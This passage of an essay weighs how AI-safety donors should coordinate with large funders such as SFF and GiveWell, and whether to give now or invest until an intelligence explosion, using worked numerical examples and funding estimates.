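| Funded it six months later, and now keeps the money | 4 |

Better records could show which row is most common. For a sample of projects that small donors funded first, researchers could check whether a large funder later took over, how long that took and whether it spent the money it had saved. They would also need to know the outcomes of projects that the large funder had evaluated and rejected. If most of those projects failed, the 40 in the first row would be illusory.

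The reply to the critique estimated that effective altruist donors were spending only about 1% of their available capital a year, which made the last row plausible. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024, so it now seems more likely to spend the money that other donors save it. But if it also reaches good projects sooner, small donors have fewer chances to fund them first. In practice, both sides recommend similar gifts: small sums for people the donor knows well, and funding for projects too odd or controversial for a foundation.

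### Waiting for someone else to pay

Displacement depends on the rule the large funder follows. The table shows what happens when someone gives $100,000 to a charity that the funder also supports.

| Large funder's rule | Change in its grant | Extra money for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | −$100,000 | $0 |
| Announce a fixed grant in advance | $0 | $100,000 |
| Pay up to half the charity's budget, when that limit applies | +$100,000 | $200,000 |

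Before it changed its name, Coefficient generally avoided providing more than half of an organisation's budget. When that limit keeps a grant from being larger, a small donor's gift leads Coefficient to give more instead of less.

When several donors like the same project, each may wait for another to pay. Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 million each, and an AI safety laboratory can use exactly $10 million. Both rank the laboratory first but disagree about which project is second best. The figures are illustrative estimates in basis points per billion dollars.

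| | Laboratory | Respirators | Nuclear talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's estimate | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Bob's estimate | 25 | 10 | 20 |

Each judges the total result of their combined $20 million by their own estimates.

| What they fund | Risk reduction by Alice's estimates | By Bob's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds respirators, Bob funds talks | 0.30 bp | 0.30 bp |
| Alice funds the laboratory, Bob funds talks | 0.40 bp | 0.45 bp |
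| Bob funds the laboratory, Alice funds respirators | 0.50 bp | 0.35 bp |
| Each pays half the laboratory's cost and gives the rest to their second choice | 0.45 bp | 0.40 bp |

Alice and Bob each do best if the other pays for the laboratory. If both wait for the other to pay, the laboratory gets nothing, and both are worse off than if either had paid alone. *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same failure, with two donors who each fund their second choice because they expect the other to fund their first.

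Cotton-Barratt and Leather looked for a fair division using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two parties' gains from cooperating and picks the split with the largest product. For each donor they calculate

t = (first choice − other donor's second choice) ÷ (own second choice − other donor's second choice)

Alice's share of the cost is then (1 + t for Alice − t for Bob) ÷ 2, limited to between 0 and 1. Here t is (30 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 2 for Alice and (25 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 1.5 for Bob, so Alice pays 75%. Each then gets 0.425 bp by their own estimate.

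Under the formula, the donor who cares more about the shared favourite pays more, so a donor can pay less by lying. If Alice claims that respirators achieve 28 bp per billion dollars, her t falls to 1.1 and her share to 31%. The solution also assumes that nobody would fund the laboratory without a deal, although either donor would rather pay for all of it than see it close. The work came mostly from one week of an internship, and its authors present it as preliminary.

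#### Splitting the gap

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes how the charity evaluator faced this problem in 2014. A donor told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell subtracted the gift from its own target, SCI would end up with $6.3 million and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between those two totals, at $6.8 million, so that donors would still have a reason to share their plans.

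For the same reason, Good Ventures announced its grants before most individuals gave. According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought a large funder could defensibly commit to a fixed share of a funding gap. The funder moves first, which gives small donors a clear target and avoids negotiating with each of them.

*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* calls the splitting policy needlessly adversarial and puts Good Ventures's fair share at over 80%, since it was so much richer than the other donors. Hoffman argues in *GiveWell* that if Good Ventures leaves a gap because it can use money better than small donors can, it is either treating them as opponents or assuming that their next-best options are worthless. The strongest point against splitting is that if small donors don't give their share, good work goes unfunded while the large funder still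 has money.

Splitting may also fail to prevent displacement. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry over across years* (2016) points out that a gap left open this year can reappear next year. Suppose a funder pays half of the gap each year and the rest carries over. A small donor who gives $1 million this year makes next year's gap $1 million smaller, so the funder gives $500,000 less. The year after, it gives $250,000 less, and its total savings eventually approach $1 million. The main effect of the small donor's gift is that the charity gets the money sooner. One-off opportunities avoid this because the gap closes permanently.

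### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed (*SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*). Evaluators read the applications and draw a curve for each one, showing how much good the first dollar would do, how quickly the benefit falls as funding increases, and the point at which more money would be useless. The funder draws similar curves for how much to trust each evaluator. They discuss and adjust the curves over several meetings.

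A computer then hands out the money about $1,000 at a time. Each portion goes to the evaluator the funder currently values most, and then to the application that evaluator currently values most. The computer accounts for each grant in all the curves before handing out the next portion. Funders can still change the final amounts.

Suppose Alice and Bob are now evaluators with equal influence over $20 million. Their estimates above apply to the first dollar each project receives. The value of an additional dollar then falls steadily, reaching zero at $15 million for the laboratory and at $20 million for each of the other two projects. At first both give to the laboratory. Bob soon switches to nuclear talks, because he values the laboratory less, and Alice later starts giving to respirators too. The laboratory ends up with $7.5 million ($5 million from Alice's half and $2.5 million from Bob's),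 the talks with $7.5 million and respirators with $5 million.

The shared favourite gets money without any waiting, but Alice still has a slight incentive to lie. If she pretended that the laboratory was worthless, Bob's half would still give it $5.6 million, and all of hers would go to respirators. By her true estimates, total risk reduction would rise from 0.317 to 0.326 bp. That is a small gain for deceiving colleagues who will read her notes and a funder who could trust her less next time.

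The procedure also deals with some disagreements about beliefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says that it favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This allows unusual ideas to get funded, but it also exposes the fund to the most enthusiastic evaluator's errors. Evaluators gain nothing by exaggerating the value of every project, because each evaluator's share is divided according to how they rate projects relative to one another.

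The S-process lets funders who join the same round avoid waiting for each other, but it can't coordinate funders who stay outside it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but its main round exceeded that because Moskovitz also took part. For funders who don't take part, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million. METR's share would have grown from $220,000 to $1.21 million with the extra $15 million. Small donors can use the list to find projects just below SFF's bar, though SFF might fund some of them the following year.

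Regranting, in which a funder gives individuals budgets to spend on their own judgement, addresses the shortage of staff time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives such budgets to people it calls speculators, who can make quick grants before a round ends. When SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, $6.15 million of the recommended money had already reached organisations through these grants. Regranting allows small, fast grants, but two regranters can still each wait for the other to fund a project first. The 2026 argument includes a proposal for large funders to repay the early supporters of projects they later expand, which would give people a reason to go first.

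SFF also offers matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give. In 2025 they made up $1.39 million of the $1.61 million it recommended for MIRI. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists the aims as widening the range of funders, encouraging other donors and reducing dependence on SFF. A binding match removes other donors' usual reason to wait, since the charity loses SFF's money if they don't give.

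However, matching makes an outside donor's gift look more effective than it is. Suppose a charity reduces risk by 20 bp per billion dollars, and SFF would otherwise spend the pledged money on work that reduces it by 15 bp per billion. A donor who gives $100,000 and triggers an equal match appears to reduce risk by 0.004 bp, or 40 bp per billion dollars donated. But SFF's $100,000 would have reduced risk by 0.0015 bp elsewhere, so the donor's true effect is 0.0025 bp, or 25 bp per billion.

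## Giving now or investing to give later

A donor can also move money between years. If $10 million would reduce existential risk more in 2030 than today, investing it until then is another way to lower total risk with the same gift. The comparison differs from one between programmes because the money can grow in the meantime. Waiting is better if

G × (later marginal cost-effectiveness ÷ present marginal cost-effectiveness) × p > 1

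where G is the factor by which the investment grows after inflation, and p is the chance that the money is still usable and that somebody uses it well.

Here is the rule for $10 million, with two illustrative growth rates.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 3 |
| Cost-effectiveness now, bp per billion dollars | 15 | 15 |
| Cost-effectiveness later, bp per billion dollars | 5 | 5 |
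| p | 60% | 60% |
| Product | 2 | 0.6 |
| Risk reduction from giving now | 0.15 bp | 0.15 bp |
| Expected risk reduction from waiting | 0.30 bp | 0.09 bp |

With these figures, the investment has to grow more than fivefold for waiting to be worthwhile.

Multiplying average growth by average usefulness can give the wrong answer, because both may depend on the same events. Suppose AI is equally likely to boom or disappoint. In a boom, the investment grows 19-fold, but a later dollar, after allowing for p, achieves only 2% of what a dollar achieves today. In a disappointment, the investment doesn't grow, and a later dollar achieves 80%. Average growth is tenfold and average usefulness is 41%, so their product is 4.1, which favors investing. But the true average is (19 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.59, which is less than 1, so the donor should give now.

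### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast episode with MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. MacAskill and Davidson argue that large donors should spend most of their money during that period rather than before it. They think investments in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, because market prices don't seem to reflect the coming changes.

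They also expect money to buy different things in the future than it does now. Today an organisation can grow only as fast as it can find and train people. AI systems that fully replace human researchers would remove that limit, and donors could put them to work on biodefence, information security, interpretability, or neglected subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill and Davidson expect prices to shift so abruptly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find bargains.

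Suppose a year of research costs $150,000 now and the same work by AI later costs $1,500 (both figures are illustrative). A donor with $1 million can buy about 7 years of research today, or about 6,700 years later if they invest the money until it has grown tenfold. But other people will be able to buy cheap research too. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra year of research is inversely proportional to the total already done, so if that total also grows a thousandfold, the 6,700 years will achieve no more than the 7 would now.

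MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that new money may crowd out theirs, and that spending too much can attract grifters. MacAskill worries more that learning to give well on a large scale may take years of real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour can shorten. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This makes sense because a donor with $100,000 can put all of it into today's best opportunity, while one with $10 billion would soon run out of good ones.

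### How fast AI investments might grow

Over three years, a return of 5% a year after inflation turns $1 into $1.16. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a later dollar, after allowing for p, achieves at least 86% as much as a dollar given now. If the return is 50% a year, the threshold falls to 30%, and at 100% a year it falls to 12.5%.

Recent returns on AI investments have been far above 5%. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, nearly 16 times as much. Early shareholders gained less, because each funding round created new shares. Anthropic has also been unusually successful, and nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

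*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) generally assumes a 5% return. A commenter suggested 50% to 100%, based on the record of hedge funds that specialise in AI. The commenter also argued that AI, robotics and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital and could grow to most of it, which would multiply an investment about 30-fold over a decade. Dickens replied that everyone can see how well these funds have done, so prices should already reflect it. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have also tended to underperform the market afterwards. He accepts that AI shares may be a good investment, but thinks anyone who expects returns that high must explain what other investors have missed.

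Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for the market's view of AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be very rich soon, and also if they expect to be dead. Either way, less money is available to lend, so interest rates rise. Economists write this as

r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate and g is economic growth. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance of dying, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. The actual US rate on 30-year loans was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

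So either investors were right that transformative AI was decades away, or they were badly wrong. Chow and colleagues think it reasonable to start by trusting the market. But they found almost no direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates, and they rely partly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and invested more in education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The paper's market data are also nearly four years old. Investors have since become much more optimistic about AI, so even if they were wrong in 2022, some of the profit from betting against them is probably gone.

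If markets underestimate AI, Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing cheaply to fund AI safety now, which is nearly the opposite of waiting. Suppose an Anthropic employee borrows $1 million against their shares at 5% a year and gives it away. Three years later they owe $1.16 million. If the shares have grown tenfold, the employee can repay the loan by selling 12% as many shares as they would have had to sell today to give the same $1 million. If the shares have collapsed, the employee may lose all of them. The timing rule still applies, because the employee could have invested the borrowed million instead, though few people would want to borrow that much to buy shares.

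### Other donors' money

In August 2026, Carol N replied to MacAskill in Manifund's newsletter. An unpublished Forethought draft had suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Carol N thinks 30% to 50% would be better. Carol N's main reason is that most future donors who expect rapid AI progress already own AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's.

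Suppose a donor has $1 billion, which is half of this year's funding. If the donor invests it and it grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that AI shareholders are waiting to give also grows tenfold. The donor's $10 billion is then 1% of $1 trillion. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of total funding, waiting cuts the donor's impact from 50 units to 1. In the rule, G is 10 but each dollar achieves a five-hundredth as much, so the product is 0.02.

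#### How much Anthropic's shareholders may give

The estimate of $100 billion a year looks too high. Anthropic published its plans for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and then sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. The shares soon traded at about $95. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, gives the last three figures below. The first is the value of the founders' pledges at the debut price.

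| Source of money | Possible value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Depends on the founders keeping their promises |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The company controls it |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate; employees choose the causes |
| Company's match for employees | $53 billion | $3 per dollar for longer-serving staff, $1 for newer staff |

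The total is about $270 billion. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $27 billion a year across all causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses a forecast of $40 billion a year from AI wealth, also based on a 10% rate. That would be about five times what the Gates Foundation gives, but would add less than 10% to US charitable giving. The forecast depends on the share prices of two companies, so the true figure could be very different.

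Only part of this money will go towards reducing existential risk. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. According to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the fund can't pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

The informal mid-2026 estimate that put this year's giving to AI safety at $1.6 billion also includes a guess that 7% of Anthropic's value, or about $100 billion at the debut price, will go to useful AI safety work. But that guess is based on the assumption that employees have pledged 65% of their shares, which would be worth about $220 billion, nearly ten times TechCrunch's figure. Using the $76 billion of employee pledges and company matches instead, and assuming the same fraction goes to useful work, lowers the total to about $70 billion.

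At 10% a year, $70 billion would provide $7 billion for AI safety annually. In Carol N's example, other donors' $7 billion would grow to $70 billion, and the donor's $10 billion would be an eighth of the total. Waiting would cut the donor's impact to a quarter of what it would be now. It would break even only if everyone else together gave no more than $10 billion in that later year. Carol N's conclusion therefore holds even under much lower forecasts, provided that impact depends on a donor's share of funding. It would not hold if cheap AI labour created so many new uses for money that $80 billion could achieve almost as much per dollar as $2 billion does now.

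The new money could also affect some kinds of work more than others. If most of it goes to technical research, as several people in the field expect, then research is the work most worth funding before it arrives. Lobbying may still be short of money afterwards, but by then some of the laws and elections it aims to influence will have been decided.

#### Work that takes time

Carol N also argues that giving now creates better opportunities within one to five years. New organisations have to work out what to do and build trust, and donors learn from grants that fail. MacAskill partly agrees. He would still fund the best present opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best use of money now is often work that lets donors spend more and better during the intelligence explosion. Carol N doubts that this work differs much from ordinary grants. Early grants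 helped MATS grow from five fellows to hundreds of participants a year, which supports that view. The timing rule should count such later effects as part of present cost-effectiveness.

Carol N argues that donors could spend more today, pointing to the $20 billion that candidates and their supporters are spending on the 2026 US elections and suggesting a $100 million donation to Manifund's own regranting programme. Neither example settles the question, because a contest that already attracts $20 billion is an expensive place to seek influence, and Manifund would benefit from the suggested donation.

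### Survival or a better future

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time a donor has made the money, either humanity will have lost control of AI, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In both cases, the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed.

In reply to a reader who quoted this, Carol N attributed the dispute to different goals. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who shares this view loses less by waiting, and may see more clearly during the intelligence explosion how to influence what comes after it.

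MacAskill and Assadi's formula, which separates the chance of survival from the value of the surviving future, can be used to compare giving now with waiting. Suppose $1 billion given now lowers existential risk by 0.15 percentage points. The donor could instead save the money until the danger has passed and spend it on improving the future. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, waiting does as much good if the later spending makes the surviving future about 0.17% more valuable (0.15% ÷ 0.9).

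If a donor expects a future in which humanity survives to achieve only 20% of its possible value, later spending would have to close just 0.04% of the gap between that future and the best one for saving to be better than giving now. The donor may find that easy to believe. A donor who expects 99% would need later spending to close about a sixth of the remaining gap. The first donor might reasonably save, while the second should almost certainly give now.

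Carol N also objects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment comes close to letting AI take over. A donor can buy useful work from AI only if the AI is already trustworthy enough to do it. Money saved for the intelligence explosion is therefore worth least if alignment turns out to be hard, which is when the world most needs the research.

### What a dollar achieves at each stage

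The informal mid-2026 estimate is one of the few attempts to quantify both sides of the timing rule. Its unit is one millionth of an averted AI takeover per $1 million, or 10 basis points per $1 billion.

| Use of a dollar available today | Millionths of an averted takeover per $1 million | bp per billion dollars | Compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits now | 1.5 | 15 | 1 |
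| Computing power during the intelligence explosion, with average investment growth | 0.4 | 4 | 0.27 |
| The same, with better investments | about 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Gaining control over resources in space afterwards | 0.5 | 5 | 0.33 |

The later figures already include investment growth, so the last column gives the complete product in the timing rule. No value in that column reaches 1, so the next dollar should go to nonprofits now. The author calls the later estimates unstable. The estimate for resources in space assumes that the money's share of world wealth grows 150-fold. With 15-fold growth, that estimate would fall to 0.5 bp per billion dollars.

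Yet the author would spend most of the available money on computing power, to run AI researchers and safety experiments when they matter most. The two views are compatible because the nonprofits can use only a small part of the money. By this estimate, funding them until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in today's money, and donors will have more than $100 billion.

The $7 billion comes from a short calculation. Spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while investments double every year. Money needed t years from now therefore costs (1.6 ÷ 2)ᵗ as much to set aside today, and adding this up over all future years gives

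$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) = $6.7 billion

The result depends on a small difference between two growth rates, both of which are uncertain. The table shows the result for different rates, and for cases where the need for money ends after five or ten years.

| Annual growth of investments | Annual growth of spending | Five years | Ten years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | $4.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
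| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | $5.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $14 billion |
| 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | $6.5 billion | $11 billion | $25 billion |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | $8.9 billion | $21 billion | Unlimited |
| 1.05-fold | 1.6-fold | $26 billion | $237 billion | Unlimited |

With ordinary returns of 5% and ten years to go, the nonprofits would need more money than donors are likely to have, leaving nothing to save. Spending may also grow faster than 1.6-fold, since Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have more than doubled each year since 2024.

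If superintelligence arrives within five years, though, the cost is well below $70 billion in every row. A donor who expects it that soon can accept having to spend some of the money later, even if they should spend the next dollar today.

### Whether savings get spent

Many new donors will put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose charities later. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) reports that Americans hold over $300 billion in these accounts and pay out about a quarter of it each year, though some of that goes to other donor-advised funds. The law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets annually but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. Allardice runs GiveDirectly and Goldberg runs Founders Pledge, so both have an interest in faster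 giving.

An average payout rate of 25% isn't slow, but some accounts have been dormant for years. Donors can also lose interest or change their values. If the chance of this were 10% a year, for example, a donor would have a 59% chance of still following the original plan after five years. MacAskill and Davidson suggest irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This protects the plan if the donor's interest or values change, but also makes the plan harder to correct if it was wrong.

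Even donors who keep their promises need people to find and judge projects. By one count, only 30 to 60 people seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million, or nearly $50 million each. At that rate, giving away $7 billion a year would take about 150 investigators. Coefficient's experience suggests that training them would be worthwhile. Its technical grants grew from $40 million to $140 million as the team tripled, without an obvious fall in impact per dollar. AI may eventually do much of this work, but someone who plans to give away billions in 2029 has good reason to pay for grantmakers now.

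Relying on money that hasn't arrived is also risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, its charitable fund disappeared within months. Some people had already left their jobs to start AI safety projects.

### Spending towards an unknown deadline

Dickens suggests a simpler method for donors who can't estimate the terms in the timing rule. Early gifts have longer to produce further benefits, and later ones draw on better information. If donors don't know which advantage matters more, he thinks they can reasonably give the same amount each year until the singularity. He assumes money no longer matters after that.

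The donor would give 20% a year if the deadline were five years away and 10% a year if it were ten. A donor who thinks the two deadlines equally likely can split the money evenly between the two plans, giving 15% of the original sum in each of the first five years and, if the deadline hasn't arrived by then, 5% in each of the next five.

Dickens applies this to a range of possible deadlines with a median of seven years. The first gift is about 20% of the starting sum rather than a seventh, because short deadlines require much larger gifts. Later gifts are smaller. A donor who followed the plan from 2026 would give away more than half the money before the end of 2029, a larger share than Carol N's range. Dickens recommends recalculating each year, since every year without a singularity changes the odds.

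The model leaves out investment returns. This hardly matters at 5% a year, but for a donor who expects 100%, the timing rule could strongly favour saving. The model also leaves out growth in other people's donations, and one reader gives earlier because those donations will probably grow.

A more detailed model from 2022 does include investment growth. A single funder divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, both of which raise the chance that advanced AI goes well. Unspent money earns a return, and the funder may get a warning shortly before advanced AI arrives. The model's creators concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and estimated that they were spending 3% or less at the time. If safety was hard, the best spending rate for the rest of the decade averaged about 35% a year with a median arrival date of 2030, and about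 6.5% with a median of 2050. The best schedules performed between 2% and 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year.

A reviewer found mistakes large enough to make these numbers unreliable. In one, the value of spending after the warning depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The model raises spending to a power below one to represent diminishing returns. A lower power should make returns diminish faster, but for amounts below one unit it makes spending look more effective. The creators replied that this error didn't affect their main results, which assumed no spending after the warning, but they hadn't yet worked through the other mistakes.

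The reviewer also questioned the assumption of a single funder. When there are several donors, each has to predict what the others will do. If most are saving for the intelligence explosion, good projects go unfunded today and the next donor should give now, but the next donor may do better to save if most are rushing to give.
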